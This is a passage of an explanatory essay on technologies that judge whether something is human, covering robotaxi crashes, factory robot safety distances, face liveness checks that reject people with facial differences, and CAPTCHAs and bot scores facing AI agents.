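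Uber's software had made the opposite assumption in Tempe. It treated an unidentified object as stationary and took it into account only if it was directly ahead. Cruise's rule was safer because it did not depend on a person still looking like a pedestrian while falling. The Cruise car still responded too late and hit her at 18.6 mph.

The two analyses differ on whether the robotaxi should have avoided her. Exponent calculated that braking at the moment she landed would only just have prevented contact, and judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman thinks the car should have reacted to the danger developing in the next lane. His argument is persuasive as a criticism of the design, because the Nissan hit her nearly three seconds before the robotaxi did, and a camera recorded that first collision. Exponent also lists the robotaxi's failure to anticipate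 that she would enter its lane as a contributing factor.

The robotaxi's front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again, dragging her for about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. According to Exponent, the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her or her legs after the impact. Her body resisted the car's movement and made its wheels rotate differently, and the car eventually stopped because the software registered that difference.

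Exponent rejects the explanation that the car dragged her because it no longer recognised her as human. When the software chose its response to a collision, it distinguished only between vehicles or other large objects and everything else. It treated everything else, including objects it could not identify, as a vulnerable road user, so restoring the label "pedestrian" would not have changed the response.

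The software tracked her position inaccurately and so inferred a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. If it had identified the impact correctly, it would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but it did not detect this because of an error in its map, so it drove on.

Exponent's distinction is sound, but a rule that protects every unidentified object works only if the car can detect the object and roughly locate it. Koopman argues that the Cruise robotaxi should not have moved without a remote operator's decision, because it had recently lost track of someone another vehicle had just hit. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the robotaxi was already pulling over.

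Cruise recalled its cars and updated their software the following month. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024, and Uber had sold its self-driving unit in 2020. The two crashes therefore provide little evidence about the error rates of robotaxis now on the road, but they are unusually well-documented cases in which a correct measurement led to a wrong decision.

### People who do not match the learned shape

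Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian researcher in inclusive design, tested driving models with a simulation of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The system did not recognise the woman as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the junction, where it would have hit her. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, a paper from the US Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), describes the test as anecdotal evidence.

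Treviranus reports that the developers later trained the models on more images of wheelchair users, and that the retrained models chose to drive into her friend with greater confidence. She suspected that they had learned how wheelchairs usually move and predicted that this one would go the other way. If so, the later failure was in predicting her friend's path, and more typical examples had made it worse. The story gives no error rate and concerns one unusual way of moving, so it cannot show how common such failures are, but it does show why adding wheelchairs to the training images may not be enough. A predictor that gave more weight to the woman's successive positions than to the direction her chair faced could have forecast her path correctly.

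Children are a much larger group whose bodies differ from the adult pattern. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), tested eight research detectors on street images and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Size probably accounts for part of the gap. A child 1.1 metres tall who is 30 metres away looks as tall in an image as an adult of 1.8 metres who is 49 metres away. More photographs of children would correct a shortage of examples, but the detector may also need sharper cameras to get enough detail.

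The same team initially found that the detectors missed people with darker skin about 7.5 percentage points more often. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), had also found that detectors were worse at detecting darker-skinned pedestrians, and neither the time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained the difference. These results come from older research models that worked mainly from camera images. A car that combines lidar with many images per second might perform much better, unless the same failure recurs from one image to the next.

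Much of the recent work on recognising people who use mobility aids has gone into collecting suitable images. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier collection of more than 17,000 images that includes people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames. All the images come from indoor settings such as hospitals, so they show little of the traffic, weather and changing light that a car encounters.

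In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) recorded volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers. They used nine categories, including separate ones for someone pushing an empty wheelchair, someone pushing an occupied one and the person sitting in it. Of the seven detectors they compared, YOLOX, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN performed best. Three methods of tracking people between images gave fairly similar results.

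The separate categories can help a system recognise an occupied wheelchair and someone behind it as two people. But if a car discards an object's history whenever its label changes, as Uber's did, it may lose the evidence of a woman's movement when she is labelled "resting" on her walker in one image and "walking" in the next. Engineers can avoid this by making every such category a subtype of "person" and keeping one track for each person when the subtype changes.

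Existing image collections recorded only that a wheelchair was present, not what kind it was. For *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) assembled 467 test images of different kinds of wheelchair, to help automated vehicles accommodate wheelchair users. Models trained on other images did well on clear pictures but worse on strongly blurred ones. Identifying a type of wheelchair is harder than noticing that someone is there, so these results do not measure how often a car would fail to detect a wheelchair user.

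A ranking of detectors also does not measure how often they miss wheelchair users compared with people on foot. That comparison requires a separate miss rate for each group, from the same detector, at the same distances and in the same light.

Human drivers set a low standard for comparison. CityLab's *Wheelchair Users Are More Likely to Be Killed in Traffic* (2015) reported Georgetown University research that found wheelchair users were a third more likely than the general public to die as pedestrians in road accidents. Police reports often failed to record whether a victim used a wheelchair, so the risk was hard to measure for human drivers too.

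### Factories that stop for anything

Factory engineers can often protect people with devices that don't have to recognise a person. A switch on the gate of a fence around the robot cuts its power when someone opens the gate. A light curtain, a row of parallel beams, stops the robot when anything interrupts a beam, whether a person or a falling box.

Where people and robots share a space, a sensor can measure the distance between them and slow or stop the robot before they get too close. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016, gives a formula for the minimum distance. In simplified notation it is

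S = H + R + B + C + Zp + Zr

where

- H is how far the person can move towards the robot before it has stopped;
- R is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake;
- B is how far it travels while braking;
- C is how far part of a body can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it;
- Zp and Zr allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

If the system does not measure how fast a person is moving, the usual assumption is 1.6 metres per second. Suppose a robot moving towards the person at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. The person can walk 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres in that time. The robot travels 0.10 metres while reacting and 0.15 metres while braking, so the minimum distance is 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89 metres. Adding 0.2 metres for how far an arm could reach into the zone undetected and 0.1 metres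 for position errors would make it 1.19 metres.

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025 and incorporated most of this specification. The first part is for robot manufacturers, and the second is for companies that install robots in a workplace. The separation method belongs mainly to the second part, because the safe distance depends on the sensors and layout as well as the robot.

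The formula does not require the machine to classify anyone, but its numbers depend on assumptions about bodies. A person running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in 0.4 seconds, and the distance before allowances would have to be 1.45 metres. Sensors also have a minimum object size. Engineers often set floor-level laser scanners to detect anything at least 70 millimetres wide, which suits an ordinary leg. The bare tube of an artificial leg may be only about 30 millimetres wide. Although the scanner is not designed to recognise humans by their shape, at that setting it could miss someone with two such legs.

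A light curtain that stops a box-stacking machine whenever anything crosses it would halt production every time a box arrived. Engineers therefore add sensors that detect an expected load and briefly suspend the curtain. These sensors have to tell loads from everything else, because if they mistake a person for a load, the curtain will not stop the machine.

In November 2023, a robot killed a man in his forties at a produce centre in South Gyeongsang, South Korea. The Yonhap news agency reported that he worked for a robotics company and was inspecting the robot's sensor. The robot, which normally lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, gripped him and pushed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. Reports at the time said the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box of vegetables.

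If that explanation is right, the robot may have had no category for humans. A system that detects only boxes can mistake a man for a box because he is standing where one should be. Cutting the power would have protected him whatever the sensor detected, but technicians sometimes have to test a sensor while the robot can move. Standard precautions then include a low speed limit and a hand-held switch that stops the robot when the technician releases it.

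### Why a car cannot stop for everything

A car could in principle follow the factory rule and slow down whenever someone nearby might reach its path before it could stop. The table shows how much space this would require if the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the maximum Uber's software allowed, and a pedestrian walks at 1.6 metres per second. The figures leave out the car's reaction time.

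| Car's speed | Time to stop | Distance to stop | How far the pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 0.6 s | 1.4 m | 1.0 m |
| 25 mph | 1.6 s | 8.9 m | 2.6 m |
| 45 mph | 2.9 s | 28.9 m | 4.6 m |

At 45 mph, the car would have to slow for anyone within 4.6 metres of its path, which on many streets includes everyone on the pavement. It can keep its speed only by predicting that most of them will stay there. At 10 mph the distance is one metre, so the car depends much less on predictions. A lower speed limit therefore protects people whom the software mislabels or whose movements it predicts badly, but it makes the journey longer.

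Unnecessary stops can also injure people. NTSB investigators list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. It is unclear from these figures how many followed unnecessary braking, but they make the risk of being hit from behind plausible. Stopped robotaxis can also block streets. Koopman recounts that before the 2023 crash, Cruise's cars had already led to disputes in San Francisco by causing congestion and getting in the way of emergency crews.

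Cruise designed the pullover manoeuvre partly to get a car out of moving traffic after an incident. That makes sense after a minor scrape, but in October 2023 the manoeuvre moved a car with a woman underneath. The car had just hit something it could not locate, and it would have been better to leave it blocking the lane until someone had checked.

Designers can rely less on recognition by making caution the default and letting a label override it only when the evidence is strong. A car would brake for any solid object in its path or moving towards that path, unless it was very confident that the object was, say, an empty bag. Under this rule, Herzberg's movement across the road would have been enough to make the car brake, even without the label "pedestrian". The car would also brake for some drifting rubbish, so it would need to leave more room and travel more slowly where such stops were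 likely.

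## Face checks: people whose faces are not accepted as faces

An online identity check turns applicants away when the result is uncertain, so a real person may lose access to a bank account, a job or a benefit. In a car that brakes for anything it cannot identify, uncertainty protects people instead.

In October 2025, the magazine WIRED reported on Autumn Gardiner, a Connecticut woman with Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the muscles of the face. She had married and wanted her new name on her driving licence. Staff at the licensing office took one photograph after another, but their system kept rejecting them. Another woman told the magazine that she could not set up an online account with the US Social Security Administration.

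In 2024 the campaign group Face Equality International surveyed 60 people with conditions such as burns, birthmarks, facial paralysis and a missing eye for its report *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*. One could not open a bank account because the app "would not approve that I was human". Another, whose job offer depended on a criminal-record check, could not upload identification to apps such as Yoti's and the Post Office's, which did not recognise the applicant's face as real.

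Among respondents who had tried bank apps or similar secure apps, 14% said the technology never worked for them and only 21% said it worked every time. The survey had 60 respondents, so that 14% is at most eight people. The group recruited respondents through social media, did not survey people without facial differences for comparison, and could not rule out ordinary technical faults, so the survey shows that these failures happen but not how common they are.

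### How a remote check can fail

A remote identity check usually has to find a face, test whether it is live and compare it with a document. Ping Identity's *Face verification*, the documentation for one commercial product, describes face detection as determining whether an image contains a face and estimating its location, size and orientation. If the software finds no face, or detects the head at the wrong angle, the check stops. A survey respondent with a small, receding jaw could not set up face unlocking because the phone kept prompting them to raise their chin. Another respondent wears gauze under skin-coloured tape, and video-call software sometimes fails to recognise that area as part of the face.

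A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera at that moment. Yoti's *MyFace Liveness Paper* (2026) stresses that the check does not establish who the person is. In an active check, the person has to do something, such as blink or turn their head. A passive check analyses the images for signs of life without requiring any such action.

The software then compares the selfie with the portrait on the document and scores how likely they are to show the same person. Surgery or a progressive condition can lower that score. One respondent tries to travel while their passport is new, in case their face later changes too much for a match.

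Only the detection and liveness stages can fail to recognise an applicant as human, since a failed comparison means that the applicant was taken for a different person. Applicants often cannot tell which stage failed, so it is hard for them to complain or to know whether a new photograph would help.

### Two error rates, and a gap between them

In the current edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, ISO (2023) defines two error rates:

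- the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks using one kind of fake that the check classifies as genuine;
- the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that the check classifies as attacks.

APCER therefore measures false acceptance, and BPCER measures false rejection. Genuine attempts include those by users with little skill or training.

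An invented example shows how the two are connected. Suppose a check scores each video for liveness from 0 to 100. Typical users average 80, silicone masks average 40, and users whose faces barely move average 65. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Threshold | Masks accepted (APCER) | Typical users rejected (BPCER) | Users with little facial movement rejected |
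|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 30.9% | 0.02% | 2.3% |
| 55 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 15.9% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 65 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 50.0% |

Raising the threshold from 55 to 65 stops about 61 more of every 1,000 masks. It also rejects about 61 more of every 1,000 typical users and 341 more of every 1,000 users whose faces move little. If the developer's test panel includes nobody from this last group, the results will not show their rejections. Even if the panel includes a few, the average hides their rejections, as in the earlier calculation about atypical bodies.

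According to *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a glossary entry by the vendor VU Security, the "levels" that liveness vendors advertise come from iBeta, a testing laboratory. They are often mistaken for part of the standard of the same name.

The ISO standard requires testers to analyse each kind of fake separately, and illustrates why with two systems that face ten kinds. One detects 90% of attacks overall but misses every attack of the tenth kind. The other detects 85% of each kind. The first is less secure despite its better average, because an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get in every time. ISO therefore also defines a version of APCER based on the most successful kind of fake. By contrast, BPCER is an average over genuine users, and its definition does not require a separate figure for the group the check serves worst.

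Both rates may leave out some people. ISO has a separate non-response rate for genuine attempts that the system does not react to. If the software never finds a woman's face, it has not classified her as an attack, so a product could have a very low BPCER and still not work for her.

### Why a prosthesis looks like an attack

A fraudster can try to fool a face check with a photograph, a video or a mask. Mitek's *Facial liveness detection* lists a prosthetic among the objects an impostor might present, and lack of motion and depth among the signs the company's software is designed to detect. These are sensible signs of a fake, but some genuine faces have them too.

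A man who has lost an eye and part of his cheek to cancer surgery may wear a silicone prosthesis, which does not blink and may be smoother than skin. If a face check detects the silicone, that measurement is accurate. The error is to treat the silicone as evidence that no living person is present. A sharper camera could make this error more likely because it could detect the silicone more easily. An artificial eye can cause the same problem on a smaller scale, since it may not turn with the other eye and its pupil does not respond to light.

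Other faces show the same signs without any prosthesis. Burn scars change the texture of skin, and Moebius syndrome, which is present from birth, paralyses muscles used to smile and blink. In the survey, 58% of respondents said that their condition affected how their face moved or expressed emotion. Face Equality International found some indication that people with such conditions had worse experiences, perhaps because of liveness checks, but judged that there was too little data to draw a conclusion.

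Removing the request to blink solves only part of the problem. FaceTec sells a check that needs no blinking, smiling or head-turning, which should help people with facial paralysis. But it collects data on skin texture and eye reflections, among other things, and users have to align their face in an oval, move the phone closer and align it again. Someone with a tremor may find that harder than blinking. EasyAML's *Can biometric verification handle a customer who can't open both eyes* says the company's own automatic liveness check requires two open eyes, so it does not work for some people who have had a stroke or have a drooping eyelid.

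### The bank customer who could not blink

The most important ruling on liveness checks came from India. NDTV's *How Acid Attack Survivor's KYC Struggle Led To Top Court's Landmark Verdict* recounts that Pragya Prasun, who cannot blink because of her injuries, went to an ICICI Bank branch in July 2023 to open an account. The staff insisted she blink for a "live photograph", part of the "know your customer" (KYC) checks banks use against fraud and money laundering. The bank made an exception for her only after an outcry on social media, according to The Telegraph India's *Supreme Court says digital access part of right to life*.

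Prasun was in the branch, where the staff could see that she was alive. A liveness check can still be useful there, because it may stop a dishonest employee from photographing a photograph instead of the customer. But the staff treated blinking, which is only one sign that a person is present, as the thing they had to prove.

According to the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Pragya Prasun & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors* (2025), the regulators did not defend compulsory blinking. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, said its rules did not require blinking and that officials could establish liveness by asking varied questions on a video call. The telecoms department said it had not made blinking the only test. However, it had ended paper-based checks for new phone connections from January 2024, and allowed them again for disabled customers that March, after Prasun complained.

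The court held that digital access is part of the constitutional right to life, and issued 20 directions. It told the Reserve Bank to have institutions adopt ways of checking liveness other than blinking, and told the telecoms department to keep the paper process available. It also required human review when accessibility problems prevent a successful check, with a named officer who can override an automated rejection. That August, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) added to its rules for video checks that the liveness test "shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs". Officers must also record their reasons for rejecting an application.

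Amar Jain, a blind lawyer and a petitioner in the original case, returned to the court in 2026. Panwar reports in *Bank, LPG apps demand eye-blink for KYC, locking out the blind* that Jain alleges banks and public bodies still use inaccessible checks. During a video call for a credit card, a bank asked him to position himself before the camera and tilt his head, but gave him no accessible way to tell whether he was in the right place. The bank later declined his application, citing credit-bureau reasons, so the episode shows a barrier in the check but doesn't prove that it caused the refusal.

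Jain also challenged a rule that, since 1 October 2026, has required customers to complete biometric authentication through Aadhaar, India's national identity system, to book cooking gas at the subsidised price. Customers who cannot or will not do this can buy smaller cylinders at the market price, if their supplier has them. The government said in September that about 274 million customers, or 89.9%, had completed the step, leaving roughly 31 million who had not. Nobody has published how many of them tried and failed. Jain argues that every channel on offer depends on the same face check, so having several does not help a person who cannot pass it. The court has asked for responses by 16 December.

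### What published tests measure

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a test of passive software. According to NIST, its computer scientist Mei Ngan gave closed eyes, blur and masks as examples of defects that some developers claim to detect. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD, face biometric ID verification* reports that only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users in the part of the test that used realistic silicone masks. The products have had three years to improve, but the result shows that defending against a good mask can mean rejecting many genuine users.

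The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested six active and 12 passive liveness detection systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* (2026) reports wide differences in their performance. The testers set goals for the two error rates, user satisfaction and speed. Facephi, a vendor, claims that an evaluation by the same department found a BPCER (the rate at which real people are rejected as fake) below 0.2% and no significant bias between demographic groups. Evaluators usually define such groups by age, sex or skin tone, not by facial difference.

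No major evaluation appears to publish a separate BPCER for people with facial differences, paralysis or prostheses. The same gap exists in software that estimates age from a face. *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read* argues that nobody has measured the disadvantage to disabled people there, because the training images leave them out or do not label them consistently.

Filling the gap would take more than a few extra volunteers. If 60 people with facial paralysis each tried a check once and all passed, the result would still be statistically compatible with a rejection rate of nearly 5%. Burns, paralysis and prostheses may cause different failures, so each would need its own group. A test would also have to count people whose faces the software never found.

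### Remedies, and what impostors could do with them

Developers reply that a looser check admits impostors, which is true if everyone is held to the same threshold. In the invented example, cutting rejections to 2.3% among users with little facial movement requires a threshold of 45, which lets through nearly a third of the masks. People with facial differences also have reason to want an effective check, because identity theft harms them too.

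The reply is much weaker as an objection to better training data. If recruiting more people with paralysis raised that group's average score from 65 to 80, its rejection rate at a threshold of 60 would fall from 31% to 2.3%, and no more masks would pass, provided their scores stayed the same. It is uncertain how much better data can help, particularly with prostheses. A detector might learn to accept a silicone cheek surrounded by living skin, but an attacker could then try a partial mask.

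A service can avoid the problem by accepting other evidence, such as a visit to a branch, paper documents or a video call with varied questions. The alternative has to be about as hard to cheat as the face check, because an impostor could also claim to be unable to blink. A branch visit or a check of original documents can meet that standard. A video call is weaker evidence than it used to be, because software can now imitate a face in real time.

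EasyAML sends a failed liveness test to a compliance officer instead of rejecting the customer. The cost of human review is predictable. If a service handles a million genuine applicants a month, rejects 2.3% of them and spends five minutes on each review, the reviews take about 1,900 hours a month, or roughly 12 full-time staff. Reviews of suspected attacks would add to this. The reviewer also needs the authority to accept someone, because if they can only ask for another selfie, the applicant will fail again.

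Interface, a King's College London project on facial difference, objects that separate routes can be more cumbersome and that the extra administration takes an emotional toll. Institutions should improve the main check for this reason, but they should offer the other routes in the meantime. They can also reduce the burden by checking customers less often. The Indian court ordered a mechanism that would let customers who have passed one institution's check authorise it to share the result with others, so that someone like Prasun would not have to repeat the dispute at every bank.

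### Google Photos and the wrong species

In June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google Photos had grouped pictures of him and a friend under the label "gorillas". The app sorts pictures by content so that users can search them. It detected the two people but classified them as the wrong species. It was not checking who Alciné was or whether he was alive.

This error does a different kind of harm from a failed liveness check. Racists have long compared Black people to apes, so the label repeated an old insult, however rarely the app made the error. Counting every wrong label equally misses this, because mistaking a person for a gorilla is far worse than mistaking a gorilla for a chimpanzee. The threshold for using the label should reflect that difference.

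Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. Former employees later told the New York Times that the company had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people. In 2018 WIRED tested the app with tens of thousands of pictures, including some of gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys, but searches for those animals returned nothing. The New York Times found in 2023 that the app still could not identify gorillas in searches.

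Removing the "gorilla" label was a reasonable emergency measure because it guaranteed that the app would not repeat the insult in that form. But the app could no longer apply the label to any picture, even one of a real gorilla, so the change is no evidence that the software had become better at recognising Black people as human.

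## CAPTCHAs and bot scores: human as a way of behaving on a web page

Website owners rarely see a visitor's face. Their sites receive requests for pages, and a program in the page can record clicks, key presses and details of the browser. An owner who wants to admit people and keep out bots therefore has to judge by behaviour, or by the traces that human behaviour usually leaves.

The best-known test of this kind is the CAPTCHA, in which a visitor types distorted letters or picks the traffic lights out of a grid of photographs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", after Turing's imitation game, although here the judge is a program. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the idea as economic. The task should take a person little effort but make it too expensive to use software to open accounts or copy pages at machine speed.

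A CAPTCHA can be useful even if programs sometimes pass it, because failed attempts cost money. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. Suppose an attempt costs a spammer one cent and an account earns him five. At a 5% success rate, each account costs him 20 cents and he loses money, but at 90% it costs about 1.1 cents and he makes a profit. Neither cost would deter a ticket tout who makes $50 a seat. A person who cannot do the task at all will be kept out however many times she tries.

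### From puzzles to scores

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed the CAPTCHA in a 2003 paper, when software was poor at reading warped letters. According to @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか？* (2026), attackers improved their software, defenders added more distortion, and people began to struggle to read the letters. In the 2010s many websites moved to photographs of traffic lights, crossings and bicycles, until software could recognise those too. Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, argues that developers can eventually automate any task with a correct answer. The company benefits when websites accept agents, but the history so far supports its argument.

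Many sites now show most visitors no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, runs in the background and gives each visit a score from 0.0 to 1.0. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) lists cursor movements, cookies, device history and browsing behaviour among the signals that reCAPTCHA analyses. More than a fifth of websites use services from Cloudflare, which offers a similar check called Turnstile.

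A low score means that a visit resembles automated traffic, but the visitor may still be human. Google's documentation describes a score of 1.0 as very likely "a good interaction". Some of the signals concern the browser or the connection more than the person. Fayolle and colleagues found in tests that one of Cloudflare's free defences let through crude programs that openly identified themselves as automated. They believe this happened because the requests came from a university's internet addresses, which have a good reputation.

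Google supplies the score, but the website's owner sets the threshold and decides what happens to visitors below it. As Agentpedia notes, the owner can be stricter about a login than about a blog comment. Google suggests starting at 0.5, which suits an owner who considers mistaking a person for a bot as bad as mistaking a bot for a person, provided the score is calibrated.

The owner can't easily check whether it is, because she seldom learns which visitors were human. The right decision also depends on how common bots are, which she may not know. Fayolle and colleagues cite estimates that bots make up between 30% and 50% of web traffic. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems count only traffic that announces itself as automated or matches a known pattern, so they can miss agents that browse like people.

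### Puzzles that programs now solve

In 2023, a team at the University of California, Irvine published a study in which 1,400 people solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs. On distorted text, people took between 9 and 15 seconds and got between 50% and 84% right. The team compared these results with figures from earlier papers, in which programs had reached 99.8% in under a second. The comparison is indirect, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

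A year later, researchers at ETH Zurich reported a program that got through Google's image challenges every time, compared with about 70% for earlier programs. It misidentified some pictures, but Google often sets several challenges in a row, and the program needed about as many as people did. MEXC News' *They Don't Work, Here's What Does* treats such results as proof that the premise of CAPTCHAs has collapsed.

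Newer measurements support this for some puzzles but not others. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) had eight models operate a web page and try to solve ten kinds of CAPTCHA. The table gives success rates for five of the models.

| Model | Distorted text | Sliding a piece into place | Clicking icons in order | Average of all ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 98.3% | 55.5% | 90.0% |
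| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 92.3% | 28.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 68.5% | 25.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 48.3% | 22.3% | 35.4% |
| Qwen-Max | 55.8% | 4.3% | 0% | 9.4% |

Models succeeded less often on cluttered pages, and even less often when the test also checked whether the clicks and drags leading to the answer were plausible. Distorted text would stop almost none of the leading models, but icon sequences would still stop the best of them nearly half the time.

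Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, tried to widen the gap between people and models again. Leading models solved some existing puzzles 80% to 100% of the time. The team designed 27 new kinds that depend on features like motion, depth, shadows and precise dragging, and the models solved these less than 10% of the time. In a small trial, people solved nearly all of them quickly. But the team had tested candidate puzzles on models first and kept those the models did badly on, so the low scores partly reflect that selection. Developers can now train models on the same kinds of puzzle.

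*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a transcript that Anthropic published of a Claude model so powerful that the company restricts access to it. The model had to pick the shape that did not match the others, but it went over the same images for so long that the CAPTCHA expired. This is only one episode, but it shows that a model that can do harder tasks may still fail a simple puzzle.

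hCaptcha, which sells CAPTCHA tests, expects such weaknesses to remain useful for years and reports that its tests regularly cut attacks by 70% to 90% in 2026. That figure doesn't count the people who gave up on the same puzzles.

### Detection rates without a human error rate

Tests of invisible detectors give widely different results. *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five products against scripted bots, browser automation tools and AI agents, with 150 automated sessions per product. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Roundtable, which ran the test, sells the product that came first, Proof of Human.

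Roundtable acknowledges that it did not measure how often the products flagged real people. A detector that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%. The company also counted every hCaptcha puzzle as a caught bot unless an AI agent solved it. People can get puzzles too, so a high score on this measure may partly reflect a tendency to show them to everyone.

*Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports a more recent vendor test, in which Resemble AI compared its own detector with six others. The company claimed its detector caught at least 98.8% of disguised agents, while the others caught between 3.1% and 14.8%. This test has the same gap, because Resemble AI gave neither a sample size nor an error rate for humans. If its detector wrongly flagged 1% of human visits, a site with a million such visits a month would turn away 10,000 of them.

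Fayolle and colleagues, who had no product to sell, sent six AI agents to nine test websites with different defences in January and February 2026. Five of the six passed reCAPTCHA v3 in their standard settings, as did three older tools that follow a fixed script. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running the model Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence. Some settings that vendors advertise as making agents harder to detect had the opposite effect.

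Yet the researchers could tell all six agents from human visitors by combining details of the connection and the browser. This suggests that better detectors are possible, but the human visits in the study all came from two computers running ordinary versions of Chrome and Firefox. The study did not test whether the method would mistake people who use screen readers, old phones or privacy tools for bots.

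### People who cannot solve the puzzle

A blind person usually browses with a screen reader, which turns a page's text into speech or braille. It can read out a description of a photograph if the page supplies one. A CAPTCHA can't supply one, because a label such as "traffic light" would also give bots the answer. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has warned about this exclusion of blind users since 2005 in its note *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*.

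The usual alternative to a picture CAPTCHA is a recording of words or digits with background noise. This doesn't help deaf people who also have trouble with the pictures, and people who are both deaf and blind can use neither version. Many blind people with good hearing fail the audio version too. In a 2009 study by Bigham and Cavender, 89 blind web users solved only 43% of audio CAPTCHAs on the first try. Those recordings are old, but more than 1,500 screen-reader users still ranked CAPTCHAs as the most troublesome feature of the web in a survey published in 2024 by the accessibility organisation WebAIM.

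The new puzzles Liu and colleagues designed are likely to make this worse. Researchers call such puzzles easy for humans because the people who took part in their studies found them easy, but a puzzle that depends on seeing shadows or movement excludes blind people for the same reason that it defeats the models. A timed puzzle, or one that requires precise dragging, could also exclude someone with a tremor.

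Background scoring helps many of these people, because most of them never see a puzzle. But it may lower the scores of people who use a computer in unusual ways. Someone who uses only a keyboard produces no cursor movements. Roundtable lists perfectly precise clicks, very even typing and typing without corrections as signs of a bot. Software that lets a paralysed man press buttons by voice may click the exact centre of each one, and dictation can enter a whole sentence at once. Whether a detector rejects him depends on how much weight it gives each signal, which companies tend to keep secret.

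Sites often send visitors with low scores to a puzzle, so the two problems can compound. For example, a site might send 5% of typical visitors and 20% of screen-reader users to a puzzle. If typical visitors fail it 20% of the time and screen-reader users fail it at the 2009 study's rate of 57%, the site stops 1% of typical visitors and 11.4% of screen-reader users at the first attempt.

People who protect their privacy face similar treatment. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, reports that websites block visitors, demand that they register or show them one CAPTCHA after another when they use a private window, defences against tracking or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their internet address. Trackers and bot detectors rely on many of the same signals, so a browser that withholds these signals from trackers also withholds them from bot detectors.

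Some of these visitors can switch the protection off, though companies can then track them across the web. But a woman hiding from a violent partner, or a journalist whose government monitors the internet, may not be able to switch it off safely.

### An AI agent acting for a real person

A test that separated people from programs perfectly would still not tell a website's owner whom to admit. The owner of a restaurant's booking site might receive any of these visits:

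| Visit | Who or what clicks | Is a person behind it? | Would the owner want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diner books a table | Person | Yes | Yes |
| The diner's AI agent books the table for her | Program | Yes | Probably |
| A tout's program books every table to resell | Program | Yes | No |
| A tout books 20 tables by hand | Person | Yes | No |
| A search engine's program reads the menu | Program | Nobody in particular | Yes |

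A bot test sorts visits by who or what clicks. When a diner has an agent book a table, the software clicks with the diner's authority, so a site that blocks the agent turns away a customer. That customer may be a blind man who uses the agent because the booking form doesn't work with his screen reader, in which case he can't book either by himself or through the agent.

Roundtable found that many AI agents refuse to attempt CAPTCHAs, although most could easily solve the ones they attempted. Puzzles may therefore favour the worse agents, because a puzzle stops an agent whose developers told it to respect such barriers but admits one that was not told to.

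Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, divides the old test into two questions: "is this a person" and "is this agent allowed". When someone uses an agent, the more useful version of the first question is whether a person is behind the visit. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes Web Bot Auth, which a site can use to begin to answer the second. A bot signs its requests cryptographically, so the site can verify which bot it is and apply its own rules. But a valid signature from a restaurant-booking agent does not prove that a person asked for the table.

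### PACT: limiting scale instead of recognising humans

In June 2026, Cloudflare announced a proposal called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. TechSpot quotes Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, calling existing tools "too generic and coarse" for a web full of AI traffic. He wants to remove friction for every visitor, human or agent.

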